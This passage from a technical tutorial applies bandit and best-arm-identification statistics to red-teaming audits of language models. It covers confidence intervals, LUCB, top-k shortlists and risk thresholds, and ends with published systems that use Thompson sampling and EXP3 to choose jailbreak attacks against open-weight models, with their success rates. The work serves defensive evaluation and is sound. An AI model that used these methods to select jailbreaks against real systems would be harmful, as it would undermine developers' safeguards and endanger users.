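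Track-and-Stop also recalculates the split after every query. Jin and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to run in parallel, so they developed the batched alternative described earlier.

### The danger of repeated checks

The boundary rises with t because the auditor checks the results repeatedly. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value if the auditor looks once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. Suppose that two attacks are equally strong, and that the auditor declares a winner as soon as the 95% interval for their difference excludes zero. With one check, this produces a false winner 5% of the time. The rate rises to about 19% with ten evenly spaced checks and about 37% with a hundred. An auditor who keeps checking indefinitely is certain to declare a winner eventually. If one attack is in fact very slightly stronger, nearly half of these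 early verdicts are wrong.

Anytime-valid intervals solve this problem by being wide enough to hold at every sample size at once. Kalyanakrishnan, Tewari and colleagues (2012), in *PAC Subset Selection in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandits*, construct one by rationing the permitted error over all possible checks. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that an attack's observed rate after u queries is too high by more than β is at most exp(−2uβ²). In round t of an audit of K attacks, they set

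β = √{ log(1.25 K t⁴/δ) / (2u) },

which makes that chance at most δ/(1.25 K t⁴). By round t an attack may have had any number of queries up to t, so they add the chance up t times, which gives δ/(1.25 K t³). The sum of 1/t³ over all rounds is about 1.202, and 1.202/1.25 is just under 1. Each attack therefore uses at most δ/K of the permitted error, and all K attacks together use at most δ, however long the audit lasts.

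The anytime interval is much wider than the ordinary one. If an attack has succeeded on 20% of 300 queries by round 1,200 of an audit of eight attacks, the ordinary interval extends about 4.5 percentage points either way, and the anytime interval extends about 24.

Later work found tighter intervals. *Almost Optimal Variance-Constrained Best Arm Identification* (2022) uses one whose width depends on the logarithm of the logarithm of the sample size, which grows very slowly. An auditor who will check only a few times, at points fixed in advance, can more simply divide the 5% chance of error among those checks, so with five checks, each interval gets 1%.

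### LUCB, a simpler rule

Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues used these intervals in an algorithm called LUCB, for lower and upper confidence bounds. In each round, the auditor finds the attack with the highest observed success rate and, among the others, the one with the highest upper bound, then queries each once more. The audit ends when the first attack's lower bound is above the second's upper bound. The auditor doesn't need to calculate an ideal split of queries and could run LUCB in a spreadsheet.

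The original form of LUCB needs about 38,000 queries with each attack to separate A from B, because both intervals have to shrink to ±2.5 points. That is roughly fifty times the theoretical minimum. Part of the excess comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the largest possible variance, and part from the t⁴ in the formula.

Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*, replaced Hoeffding's bound with intervals based on the divergence d, which are narrower when success rates are low. Garivier and Kaufmann compared this version, KL-LUCB, with Track-and-Stop at a 10% permitted chance of error. With five arms at 0.30, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18, KL-LUCB took 2,716 samples on average and Track-and-Stop took about 1,400. With four arms between 0.40 and 0.50, the averages were 8,437 and about 4,000.

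Much of that difference comes from the stopping rule. An elimination method that samples every surviving arm equally, but uses a likelihood-ratio test to decide when to stop, took 4,516 samples on the four-arm problem, only slightly more than Track-and-Stop. On the five-arm problem it took 3,078 samples and did worse relative to Track-and-Stop, because the best arm's ideal share of samples there is larger than any single rival's. In the eight-attack example, the ideal shares of A and B are almost equal, so elimination with a likelihood-ratio test should do nearly as well as Track-and-Stop.

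An algorithm with a stronger theoretical guarantee can still need more samples in practice. *Best-Arm Identification in Correlated Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports that LUCB beat lil'UCB in experiments, although lil'UCB has the stronger guarantee. It also reports that tighter confidence intervals improved LUCB.

### Accepting an attack that is nearly the strongest

Most of the queries go to distinguishing between attacks with similar success rates, and these differences may not matter. A developer who has to fix an attack that works 20% of the time gains little from knowing that another works 19% of the time. The auditor can instead make the weaker claim that no attack in the library is more than two percentage points stronger than the chosen one.

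*An ε-Best-Arm Identification Algorithm for Fixed-Confidence and Beyond* (Jourdan, Degenne and Kaufmann, 2023) gives the lower bound on the number of queries for this problem when outcomes are normally distributed. With a tolerance of ε, the number of queries depends on (Δ + ε)² instead of Δ². Checking that an attack is within ε of the strongest is as hard as checking that it would be the strongest if its success rate were ε higher. The table applies this to attack A and a single rival, allowing a 5% chance of error and using the same approximation as above.

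| Rival's true rate | Minimum queries, no tolerance | Tolerance of 2 points | Tolerance of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1,220 | 620 | 310 |
| 0.19 | 33,300 | 3,700 | 920 |
| 0.20 | no finite number | 8,500 | 1,400 |

Allowing a tolerance saves the most queries when the attacks' success rates are close. It removes about half the queries needed to separate 0.20 from 0.15, and nearly 90% of those needed to separate 0.20 from 0.19. It also allows the audit to end even if two attacks are exactly tied. The guarantee holds whatever the gaps are, whereas Bechhofer's indifference zone guarantees a reliable choice only when the best option has a clear lead.

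The stopping rules need only a small change. In LUCB, the audit ends once the rival's upper bound is less than ε above the leader's lower bound. The algorithm of Jourdan and colleagues, EB-TC, compares the leader with the rival for which

(observed gap + ε) / √(1/N_leader + 1/N_rival)

is smallest, and sends the next query with one of the two. The choice of queries depends on neither the budget nor the permitted error, so an auditor whose funding ends early still has a recommendation with a known guarantee. Jourdan and colleagues found that the ε in this formula should be at least as large as the tolerance in the signed statement. A larger value costs little, but a smaller one makes the algorithm perform very badly.

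The auditor can also choose the tolerance after seeing the results, because there is at least a 95% probability that LUCB's anytime-valid intervals contain every attack's true strength throughout the audit. If the rival's upper bound is three points above the leader's lower bound when the funding ends, the auditor can certify with 95% confidence that no attack in the library is more than three points stronger than the leader.

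### Measuring the winner again

The signed statement names an attack, but readers of the audit will also want to know how often that attack works. The winner's observed success rate tends to be too high, because an attack is more likely to win if it got lucky results. The early results of the survivors in Sequential Halving are biased upward for the same reason.

If ten attacks all have a true success rate of 10% and the auditor sends 100 queries with each, the observed rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the highest will be about 14.6% on average. With a hundred such attacks, the highest will be about 17.5% on average. This overestimate is small when one attack is clearly ahead. If A and B have 300 queries each, the winner's observed rate is only about 0.3 points too high on average.

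A stopping rule adds to the bias. The auditor stops when the leading attack seems far enough ahead, and this happens sooner when that attack has, by chance, succeeded more often than its true rate. Estimates for losing attacks are biased low, because a method that drops an attack after a run of failures collects no further data to correct the estimate.

The remedy is to measure the winning attack again on requests that were not used to choose it. With 400 fresh requests, an attack that works 20% of the time gets a 95% interval of about plus or minus 4 percentage points. An ordinary interval is valid because the auditor fixes the sample size in advance and analyzes the results only once. Repeating the old requests would not help, because a deterministic target would only reproduce the first result.

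The auditor should therefore set these requests aside before the audit begins, which is difficult with a small test set. In the audit by Timm and colleagues, using all 72 requests per domain for the second measurement would still give an interval of about 9 points either way. When fresh requests are unavailable, the auditor can report the winner's anytime-valid interval. This interval is much wider, but it holds for every attack throughout the audit, and therefore for the winner when the audit stops.

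A lower rate for the top attack in the second measurement doesn't justify naming the runner-up instead, because the runner-up's rate still comes from the old data. A fair comparison would need fresh requests for both.

### Weighing mistakes against the cost of queries

Allowing a 5% chance of error is a convention, and meeting it can cost more than it saves. Suppose a query costs 10 cents, including the judge, and naming the wrong attack would cost the developer $1,000 in misdirected work. If the two strongest attacks succeed at rates of 0.20 and 0.19, a 95% guarantee takes at least 33,300 queries, or $3,330. Choosing between them by coin toss would cost $500 on average.

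Harding and Kandasamy (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Costs in Best Arm Identification*, drop both the fixed budget and the fixed confidence. They minimise

P(wrong attack) + c × E[τ],

where c is the price of a query as a fraction of the cost of a mistake, here 0.0001. For A and B with an even split, the total is lowest at about 360 queries with each attack. The queries cost $72, and the remaining 3.8% chance of a mistake costs another $38 on average. With rates of 0.20 and 0.19, the best even split uses about 280 queries with each attack and still names the wrong one 38% of the time. The total is about $440, so querying saves only $60 compared with the coin toss.

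Harding and Kandasamy proved that every method has a threshold of this kind. For two attacks with outcomes of 0 or 1, the threshold is a gap of about √c/2, which is half a percentage point in this example. Below that gap, no method can guarantee an expected total cost of less than a quarter of the cost of a mistake, and guessing has an expected cost of half that of a mistake.

The DBCARE algorithm doesn't require the gap as an input. Each round, it sends one query with each remaining attack and drops any attack that is clearly behind the leader. It stops when one attack is left or the remaining attacks reach a query cap. With k attacks left, the cap is 1/(k × e × c) queries per attack, where e is about 2.718. The cap rises from about 460 for eight attacks to about 1,840 for the last two, so dropping weak attacks leaves more queries for comparing the close ones.

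In simulations with two arms and the same c, DBCARE did well at every gap tested, while each conventional method did badly at some. A fixed budget of 10 samples was too small for moderate gaps, a budget of 500 was wasteful for large ones, and fixed-confidence methods used far too many samples on small ones.

DBCARE is less convincing on the eight-attack example. Its test for dropping an attack is so cautious that, after 460 queries each, an attack must trail the leader by about 20 points to be dropped, and even G and H trail A by only 18. In most runs DBCARE would therefore drop nothing and split about 3,700 queries evenly. B would beat A about 2.3% of the time, which is worse than Sequential Halving does with 2,400 queries. The accounting is still useful to an auditor who prefers another algorithm, because it lets them set a budget by estimating what a mistake would cost.

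Harding and Kandasamy also analyse a version in which the penalty is simple regret, the difference in success rate between the best attack and the one named. This suits an audit in which naming an attack with a 19% success rate instead of one with a 20% success rate does little harm.

### Attacks that cost different amounts

Some attacks cost more per query than others, for instance because they use longer prompts or produce longer responses for the judge to read. Kanarios, Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Cost Aware Best Arm Identification*, look for the strongest arm at a fixed confidence and the lowest total cost. For two arms with normally distributed outcomes of variance 1 and prices c₁ and c₂, they proved that as the permitted error δ becomes small, the expected cost is at least about

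2(√c₁ + √c₂)²/Δ² × log(1/δ).

To reach this minimum, the auditor allocates queries to each attack in inverse proportion to the square root of its price per query. If a query costs 9 cents with one attack and 1 cent with the other, the cheaper attack gets three times as many queries, and the total cost is 20% lower than with an even split. With two attacks of equal variance, the saving never exceeds half the cost of an even split, so an auditor can ignore small differences in price.

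Kanarios and colleagues give a three-arm example in which the strongest arm costs 1 per sample, the second 0.1 and the third 0.01. Ordinary Track-and-Stop took 46% of its samples from each of the first two arms. Cost-aware Track-and-Stop took 23% from the strongest arm and 72% from the second. They also propose a simpler elimination method based on the square-root rule, which they have not proved optimal for more than two arms. In their simulations, it performed about as well as cost-aware Track-and-Stop and ran much faster, taking 58 seconds instead of 1,995 for 1,000 runs with 0-or-1 outcomes.

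The same approach works if the judge compares two responses instead of scoring each one. *Cost-Aware Best Arm Identification via Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) uses it to find the best of several language models from Chatbot Arena data, in which people choose between two models' answers. Accounting for each model's price lowered the total cost on every dataset in the paper. The method assumes that one option beats each of the others more than half the time.

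An audit may also have several limits at once, such as money, calls per minute and hours of human judging. Li and Cheung (2026), in *Learning with a Budget*, adapt Sequential Halving to this case by rationing every resource across the rounds, although they fix the budgets rather than the confidence. They prove that unpredictable consumption can make the problem strictly harder even if the average stays the same. An attack that usually needs no human review but occasionally needs an hour can therefore be harder to plan for than one that always needs a few minutes.

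## Choosing the top attacks and sorting attacks against a risk limit

A developer often needs to know more than which attack is strongest. A regression suite, the fixed set of tests a team reruns after each change to a model to check that old weaknesses have not returned, needs several attacks. A release decision may depend instead on whether any attack has a success rate above a set limit. *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier, 2016) compares choosing the k strongest arms to a contest and sorting arms against a limit to an exam. Whether an attack exceeds the limit depends only on its own success rate, while its place in the top k also depends on the success rates of the other attacks.

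### Gaps for a shortlist

To choose the k strongest attacks, the auditor has to find the boundary between the kth strongest attack and the (k + 1)th, but doesn't need to rank the attacks on either side. Bubeck, Wang and Viswanathan (2012), in *Multiple Identifications in Multi-Armed Bandits*, therefore measure each attack's gap across that boundary. For an attack in the top k, the gap is its success rate minus that of the (k + 1)th strongest. For any other attack, the gap is the success rate of the kth strongest minus its own.

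| Attack | True success rate | Gap, k = 2 | Gap, k = 3 | Gap, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| C, D | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| E, F | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| G, H | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Sum of 1/gap² | | 1,618 | infinite | 2,057 |

With k = 2, A and B no longer compete with each other, but B now has two close rivals, C and D. The sum of 1/gap² is about 1,618, compared with 1,151 for finding the single strongest attack. The extra difficulty is smaller than these figures suggest, because results for weaker attacks vary less. Kaufmann and colleagues proved a lower bound that takes this into account. When the permitted error δ is small, the expected number of queries is at least about log(1/δ) times

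Σ 1/d(μ_a, μ_{k+1}) over the top k attacks + Σ 1/d(μ_a, μ_k) over the others,

where d is the same divergence as before. The sum is about 347 for k = 2 and 319 for k = 1, a difference of only 9%. The bound is not tight, since the exact figure for k = 1 is 557, but it suggests that a shortlist of two costs little more than a single winner.

### Two algorithms for picking k attacks

Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues designed LUCB for any k, and finding the single strongest attack is the case k = 1. In each round, the auditor splits the attacks into the k with the highest observed rates and the rest. The auditor then queries two attacks once more each, the one with the lowest lower bound in the leading group and the one with the highest upper bound among the rest. The stopping rule is the same as for a single attack.

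With k = 2, LUCB spends most of its queries on B and on whichever of C and D currently looks more dangerous, so B gets about twice as many queries as C or D. With the original, very wide intervals, B gets about 57,000 queries and C and D get about 29,000 each. LUCB doesn't finalize any of the shortlist until it stops, so an attack with unlucky early results can still get onto it.

*The Simulator* (2017) keeps this procedure but changes the confidence bounds, and calls the result LUCB++. In the worst case, any algorithm has to sample each of the top k arms in proportion to log(K − k) and each of the others in proportion to log k. When the list is short and the library is large, the many weak attacks therefore need a smaller correction than the few strong ones. If all the gaps are equal, LUCB++ matches this pattern almost exactly.

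For a fixed budget, Bubeck and colleagues extended Successive Rejects into Successive Accepts and Rejects (SAR), which uses the same schedule. At the end of each phase, the auditor calculates every remaining attack's observed gap and decides on the attack with the largest gap. The auditor shortlists that attack if it has the highest observed rate and rejects it otherwise. Either way, the attack gets no more queries.

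For k = 2, SAR usually rejects G and H first, then accepts A and rejects E and F in some order. That leaves B, C and D as candidates for the second place. SAR gets the pair wrong about 1.5% of the time, compared with about 5.5% for an even split of the same budget.

Ordinary Successive Rejects can also produce a shortlist if the auditor stops when k attacks are left. But it cannot accept an attack early, so it keeps querying A long after A has clearly earned a place on the shortlist. Bubeck and colleagues compared the methods on six artificial problems with 4 to 30 arms, for every k from 2 to K − 1. SAR always beat uniform sampling, which often beat Successive Rejects. A third method, Gap-E, did slightly better than SAR but needs the sum of 1/gap² in advance.

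SAR's probability of error is provably at most 2K² × exp{ −(n − K) / [8 × L(K) × H2] }, where H2 now uses the top-k gaps and equals 1,200 for k = 2. With 2,400 queries this bound is about 114. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the bound is as uninformative here as those for the single strongest attack.

Anyone who implements SAR also has to correct the published pseudocode. When two attacks and one place remain, the attacks' observed gaps are equal, and the pseudocode breaks the tie arbitrarily. *Top Feasible-Arm Subset Identification in Constrained Multi-Armed Bandit with Limited Budget* (2024) points out that SAR can then reject the weaker attack and finish without accepting the stronger one, which leaves the shortlist one attack short. The pseudocode also fails to stop once all k places are full. Both problems are simple to fix by giving any remaining place to the last surviving attack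 and ending the run when the shortlist is full.

### Why three attacks is the wrong number

With k = 3, C and D tie for third place. {A, B, C} and {A, B, D} are both correct answers, but a fixed-confidence method without a tolerance has no finite expected number of queries. With a fixed budget, the tie does little harm because the auditor gets one of two equally good lists. The auditor still can't claim that the third attack is stronger than the fourth.

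LUCB handles ties through its tolerance ε. With probability 1 − δ, every attack it shortlists is at most ε weaker than the true kth attack. Its expected number of queries depends on a sum in which any gap smaller than ε/2 counts as ε/2. For k = 3, that sum is about 21,600 with a tolerance of two points and 6,600 with a tolerance of four. C and D account for 20,000 of the first figure and 5,000 of the second, so most of the effort still goes into comparing C with D, which makes no difference to the suite.

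Changing k often saves queries. Both k = 2 and k = 4 put the boundary between groups of attacks that differ by five points. The auditor doesn't know the groups in advance, but can allow a range, such as two to four attacks, and choose the final number when the results show a clear gap. Another option is to ask for any k of the best m arms, as Roy Chaudhuri and Kalyanakrishnan (2019) propose in *PAC Identification of Many Good Arms in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*. Any three of the best four would be acceptable here, so the auditor would never have to separate C from D. However, the list might leave out A, which would be a problem if the suite is supposed to include the strongest attack.

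### Strong attacks that reach the same requests

Individually strong attacks can still make a weak suite. If attack B is a minor variant of attack A, it may succeed mostly on requests where A also succeeds, so adding it would reveal few new failures. A suite should usually have high joint reach, the share of requests on which at least one of its attacks succeeds.

Suppose the auditor has run the eight attacks on the same 100 requests, with the results below. F, G and H succeed only on requests where A also succeeds.

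| Attack | Successes | New requests after A | New requests after A and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | – | – |
| B | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| D | 10 | 9 | – |
| E | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The two strongest attacks, A and B, together cover 22 requests, while A and D cover 29. E succeeds only a third as often as B but adds more requests to A's total than B does. C and D tie individually, but D adds more to A's total because it overlaps less with A.

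The usual method for choosing such a suite is greedy maximum coverage. The auditor starts with the attack that reaches the most requests, then repeatedly adds the one that reaches the most new requests. Here the auditor picks A, then D, then C, which together reach 33 requests.

Greedy selection is not always optimal. Suppose attacks Y and Z each succeed on 18 requests, with no overlap, and attack X succeeds on 20, ten shared with Y and ten with Z. The greedy method picks X first and reaches 28 requests with two attacks, although Y and Z together would reach 36. However, at every step, at least one attack in the best possible suite of size k would close at least 1/k of the gap between the current reach and that suite's reach, so the greedy choice closes at least that much. After k picks, the remaining gap is therefore at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the best possible reach, which is 25% for two attacks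 and never more than 37%.

Choosing for joint reach also requires running the attacks on the same requests, because joint reach depends on which requests each attack succeeds on. SAR and LUCB need only each attack's success count, so each attack can run on its own requests. SAR could also reject E before the auditor notices that it reaches requests A doesn't. But if the target is deterministic, once A is in the suite the auditor needs to test the other attacks only on the requests where A failed. If the table's shares are the true ones, running the attacks on the same 100 requests ranks D's contribution above B's about 98% of the time.

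*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li) provides some evidence that different attackers find different weaknesses. Three language models acted as attackers in 21 scenarios, and together they found up to 2.4 times as many unique successful attacks as the best one alone. The ratio would be 1 if the other two had found nothing new, and it can't exceed 3. It counts distinct attacks rather than requests reached, so it is only indirect evidence of how many requests the attackers can reach together.

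They also found that targets with similar average success rates can be vulnerable in different scenarios. Attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against GPT-5.4, but in one scenario the rates were 60% and 7%, respectively. A suite chosen on one target may therefore have much less joint reach on another.

### Sorting attacks against a limit of 0.12

Suppose the developer's policy is to fix every attack that succeeds more than 12% of the time. Only A and B of the eight attacks exceed this limit. An attack's gap is now the distance between its success rate and 0.12.

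Locatelli and colleagues developed the Anytime Parameter-free Thresholding algorithm (APT) for this problem. The auditor first queries each attack once. After that, the next query always goes to the attack with the smallest value of

√(number of queries so far) × (|observed rate − limit| + ε),

where ε is a tolerance that the auditor may set to zero. When the budget runs out, the auditor classifies each attack by whether its observed rate has reached the limit.

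The index is small for attacks that have had few queries or whose observed rate is close to the limit, and these are the attacks whose verdicts are least certain. Each new query raises an attack's index until another attack has the lowest value. APT therefore tends to equalize the number of queries times the squared gap across attacks, so each attack's share of the queries is proportional to 1/gap². This is close to the best fixed split an auditor could choose if they knew the gaps.

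The table shows this split for a tolerance of zero. The last column shows roughly how many queries are needed to settle each attack with a 5% chance of error. Each query with an attack of true rate μ adds d(μ, 0.12) to the evidence on average, and the total needed is log(1/0.05), or about 3.0.

| Attack | Gap to the limit | 1/gap² | Share of queries | Queries to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 156 | 2% | 116 |
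| B | 0.03 | 1,111 | 16% | 751 |
| C, D | 0.02 | 2,500 each | 36% each | 1,503 each |
| E, F | 0.07 | 204 each | 3% each | 104 each |
| G, H | 0.10 | 100 each | 1.5% each | 43 each |

The sum of 1/gap² is about 6,880, roughly six times the value for finding the strongest attack. Attacks C and D, which a developer might consider fairly minor, account for 73% of this sum and 72% of the roughly 4,200 queries in the last column.

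A budget of 2,400 queries is therefore too small for a reliable sort. An even split would put at least one attack on the wrong side of the risk limit about 30% of the time, and a fixed split in the table's proportions about 17% of the time. Reducing the error to 5% takes about 7,500 queries with the even split and about 4,000 with the table's proportions. The 1/gap² rule could still be improved for success-or-failure outcomes, because it ignores variance. It gives A only about 55 of the 2,400 queries, although A's results vary the most.

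A tolerance reduces the number of queries here too. With ε = 0.01, mistakes on attacks with true rates between 0.11 and 0.13 don't count. Every gap in the sum grows by 0.01, so the sum falls by half, to about 3,450.

### What theory guarantees for APT

For a budget of T queries, Locatelli and colleagues proved that the chance of any mistake with APT is at most

exp{ −T/(64R²H) + 2 log[(log T + 1)K] },

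where H is the sum of 1/(gap + ε)² and R is 1/2 for outcomes scored 0 or 1. They also proved a lower bound. For normally distributed outcomes with variance 1, every algorithm has some problem of the same difficulty on which its chance of a mistake is at least

exp{ −3T/H − 4 log[12(log T + 1)K] }.

Both bounds shrink exponentially in T/H, so APT is optimal up to constants once the budget is large enough. For the eight attacks, the upper bound falls below 1 only after about a million queries, so it doesn't help in choosing a budget.

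Sorting against a limit avoids the extra factor of log K that Carpentier and Locatelli found for the best-arm problem. The limit is a known reference point, so the auditor can judge each attack without estimating the others. The lower bound holds even when the algorithm is given every arm's distance from the limit and has to determine only which side one of them is on.

By the same reasoning, an auditor who knew the success rates of attacks k and k + 1 could set a limit halfway between them and use APT to find the top k. For k = 2, that limit would be 0.125. In practice, old results from a similar target might suggest a limit, but the target may have changed.

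APT doesn't take the budget, the gaps or the spread of the outcomes as inputs, so an auditor can stop it at any time and still use the results. Locatelli and colleagues tested it on three artificial problems with ten arms, a limit of 0.5 and 500 queries. The only methods that beat it were given the true difficulty of the problem, and they did about as badly as uniform sampling if another of their settings was wrong.

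### Asking whether any attack exceeds the limit

If a single attack above the limit is enough to block a release, the auditor doesn't need to sort the others. Kano, Honda and colleagues (2017), in *Good Arm Identification via Bandit Feedback*, call an arm good if its expected reward is at least the limit. Their algorithm reports each arm as soon as it confirms that the arm is good, and stops when no good arms are left. An auditor who needs only one can end the audit at the first report.

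Once the auditor has singled out A, confirming it takes about 116 queries, whereas showing that C is below the limit takes about 1,500. If the auditor first screens the library with 50 queries for each of the eight attacks, A leads about two-thirds of the time, and confirming it brings the total to about 520. If B leads instead, the total is about 1,150. Both totals are far below the 4,200 queries for a full sort.

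The auditor has to decide how much to explore before committing to a candidate. More queries with the current leader bring its confirmation closer, but another attack may be easier to confirm. Kano and colleagues call this the dilemma of confidence. Their algorithm, HDoC, always queries the attack with the highest value of

observed rate + √[log t / (2N)],

where t is the total number of queries and N is the number with that attack. It reports the attack as good once a separate, stricter lower bound reaches the limit. The permitted error δ affects the stricter bound but not the formula for choosing queries. A lower δ therefore adds many queries for the attacks that the algorithm reports, but very few for the rest.

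To provide its guarantee, HDoC uses wide confidence intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality. With a permitted error of 5%, its lower bound for A reaches 0.12 after about 1,660 queries if A's observed rate stays at 0.20. Dropping C takes about 34,000 queries. Kano and colleagues expect that methods based on the divergence d could reduce these query counts.

They also proved that finding the first of m good arms takes an average of at least

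[log(1/2δ) − m] / d(μ₁, limit)

queries, where μ₁ is the highest success rate. With δ = 5% and two good attacks, this is only about 12, so the bound becomes useful only when the permitted error is much smaller.

One could also treat the limit as an extra arm with a known success rate and run a best-arm algorithm to find out whether any attack exceeds it, but this wastes queries on ranking A above B. *Near Optimal Non-asymptotic Sample Complexity of 1-Identification* (Li and Cheung, 2025) presents a method for finding out only whether any arm exceeds the limit, called Sequential Exploration-Exploitation (SEE). SEE first looks for a promising arm with a loose error tolerance, then tests that arm on fresh samples at the required tolerance. If the test fails, it returns to the search with a stricter tolerance. With the default settings and a required error of 5%, SEE can answer "none" from the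 fourth phase onwards, when its search tolerance has fallen to about 1.2%.

SEE's guarantee also holds when an attack lies exactly on the limit. In that case, HDoC's upper bound on the number of samples becomes infinite, even if another attack is clearly above the limit. Li and Cheung's bound for SEE stays finite because an auditor who has confirmed A does not need to classify the borderline attack.

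### Why "none" costs more than "one does"

Evidence about one attack can prove that some attack exceeds the limit. To answer "none", the auditor needs evidence about every attack in the library. As the permitted error goes to zero, and for normally distributed outcomes with variance 1, the best possible average number of queries divided by log(1/δ) approaches

- 2/gap² for the strongest attack, if some attack exceeds the limit
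- the sum of 2/gap² over all attacks, if none does.

Suppose the developer fixes A and B and the other six success rates stay the same. The correct answer changes from "one does" to "none does", and the number of queries needed to settle it rises from about 116 to about 3,300. Most of these queries go to C and D.

The number of queries needed grows with the number of attacks, even when none is especially close to the limit. Confirming that a single attack with a success rate of 0.16 exceeds the limit takes about 430 queries. If all eight attacks have a rate of 0.08, which is as far below the limit as 0.16 is above it, clearing them takes about 2,800 queries, and clearing a hundred such attacks takes about 35,000. A later section covers what an auditor can conclude about a whole library when every query fails.

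Finding an attack above the limit can also become cheaper as more attacks exceed it, because the auditor needs to search only part of the library. Li and Cheung (2026), in *Closing the Gap on the Sample Complexity of 1-Identification*, describe the difficulty by the smallest value, over all j for which the jth strongest arm exceeds the limit, of

log(1/δ)/gap_j² + H(j).

The first term is the number of queries needed to confirm the jth arm. H(j), the number needed to find an arm at least that strong, is a sum over the whole library, divided by j. A weaker attack may therefore take fewer queries to find if many others are at least as strong.

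Their algorithm takes advantage of this without knowing how many good arms there are. It shuffles the library and runs separate searches on the first attack, the first two, the first four and so on, giving each search one query in turn. With eight attacks there are four searches. If good attacks are common, a search on a small group will probably finish early, but only the search on the full library can return "none". The total number of queries is within logarithmic factors of the minimum. However, the searches don't share results, so the algorithm may help little when the library is small.

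*The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (2019) applies the same idea to finding several arms above a limit. It notes that searching a larger group than necessary can help, because the group may contain stronger arms that take fewer samples to confirm.

### Choosing the question and the limit

The choice between finding the top k attacks and sorting every attack against a risk limit should depend on what the developer will do with the result. A top-k list suits a team with a fixed amount of engineering time or a fixed number of places in a regression suite. The list always contains k attacks, even if all of them are harmless or many more than k are dangerous. A full sort is worth the queries it uses when the developer has promised to fix every attack above the limit, or when a report must include a verdict on each attack.

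For a release decision, an auditor should usually start by testing whether any attack's success rate exceeds the risk limit. The auditor can stop after confirming one such attack, which saves queries and lets the developer start on a fix. After the fix, the auditor has to test again, because the first audit may have stopped before the auditor could tell whether other attacks also exceed the limit. If the developer expects several rounds of fixes, sorting every attack against the limit at the start may save time, although the fixes may also change the success rates of attacks already sorted.

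The choice of limit can change the number of queries needed more than the choice of algorithm does. The table below uses the same rough calculation as before, with a 5% chance of error for each attack. For the question of whether any attack exceeds the limit, the calculation assumes that the auditor has already singled out A.

| Limit | Attacks above it | Queries to show whether any exceeds it | Queries to sort all eight |
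|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | A, B, C, D | 37 | 2,970 |
| 0.10 | A, B (C and D exactly on it) | 67 | no finite number |
| 0.11 | A, B | 87 | 12,300 |
| 0.12 | A, B | 116 | 4,170 |
| 0.175 | A | 1,430 | 3,160 |
| 0.30 | none | 270 | 270 |

Limits of 0.11 and 0.12 divide the attacks the same way, but a full sort takes about three times as many queries at 0.11. A limit of 0.30 takes few queries, even though the auditor has to clear the entire library, because every attack is far below it. A limit of 0.175 takes many queries for both questions because A is only 2.5 percentage points above it.

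The limit should come from the harm the developer is willing to accept. An auditor shouldn't move it after seeing the results just to save queries, because a developer could use the same freedom to put an inconvenient attack below the limit. If small differences around the limit don't matter, the policy can state a tolerance in advance, such as 12% plus or minus one percentage point, and the report can list an attack as borderline if it still can't be classified.

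## Three systems that use bandits to choose attacks

Three published red-teaming systems choose attacks with bandit algorithms that minimise regret. They differ most in the number of queries per arm. One has about 129, another has as few as ten, and the third has too many arms to try more than a tiny fraction of them.

### Seventy attacks, one query per request

*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* describes the first system, built by Prarabdh Shukla and colleagues. Its arms are 70 known attacks, and its targets are 15 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). For each of 9,036 learning requests, the system picks one attack, sends one query and gets a score of 0 or 1 from a judge model. It then applies what it has learned to 1,239 test requests. Trying every attack on every learning request would take 70 times as many queries, or 632,520 per target.

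To compare different rules on the same data, the researchers collected and judged a response for every combination of attack, request and target, about 12 million in all. Only later users of the system would therefore see the 70-fold saving in queries.

Two of the rules they tested are EXP3 and Thompson sampling. EXP3, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced, gives each of the n attacks a weight and chooses an attack with probability

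(1 − λ) × (its weight / total weight) + λ/n.

When the chosen attack succeeds, EXP3 multiplies its weight by exp{λ/(n × probability)}, where probability is the chance EXP3 had given that attack of being chosen. Rarely chosen attacks therefore gain more from each success, which makes up for having fewer chances. λ is the share of queries for which EXP3 picks an attack uniformly at random, and its standard value for 70 attacks and 9,036 queries is about 0.14. Implementing the formula for λ as printed in the paper would set λ to 1 and make every choice uniformly random, because the printed formula omits the number of queries.

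Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each attack's possible success rates. The distribution starts flat and narrows as results come in. Before each query, the algorithm draws one random rate from each distribution and uses the attack with the highest draw. An attack with few queries still has a wide distribution, so the algorithm occasionally draws a high rate for it and tries it again.

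EXP3's guarantee needs no statistical assumptions about how the results arise, so it would hold even if success rates changed during the run. Thompson sampling assumes that they stay fixed. The targets here never changed, so EXP3's broader guarantee brought no benefit. In one experiment, where the learning and test requests came from different subject areas, Thompson sampling succeeded on 84.6% of test requests, averaged over the 15 targets, and EXP3 on 73.0%. Part of this gap arises because EXP3 still chooses 14% of its attacks at random after it has finished learning. A third rule, which saw the results of all 70 attacks on every learning request, reached 86.2%, only 1.6 points above Thompson sampling, with 70 times as many queries.

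Learning separately for each target also helped. Against OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, one of the strongest attacks overall succeeded 6% of the time, while Thompson sampling reached 49%. The paper's headline success rate of 97% is a different measure, which allows five attacks per test request and counts the request as a success if any of them works.

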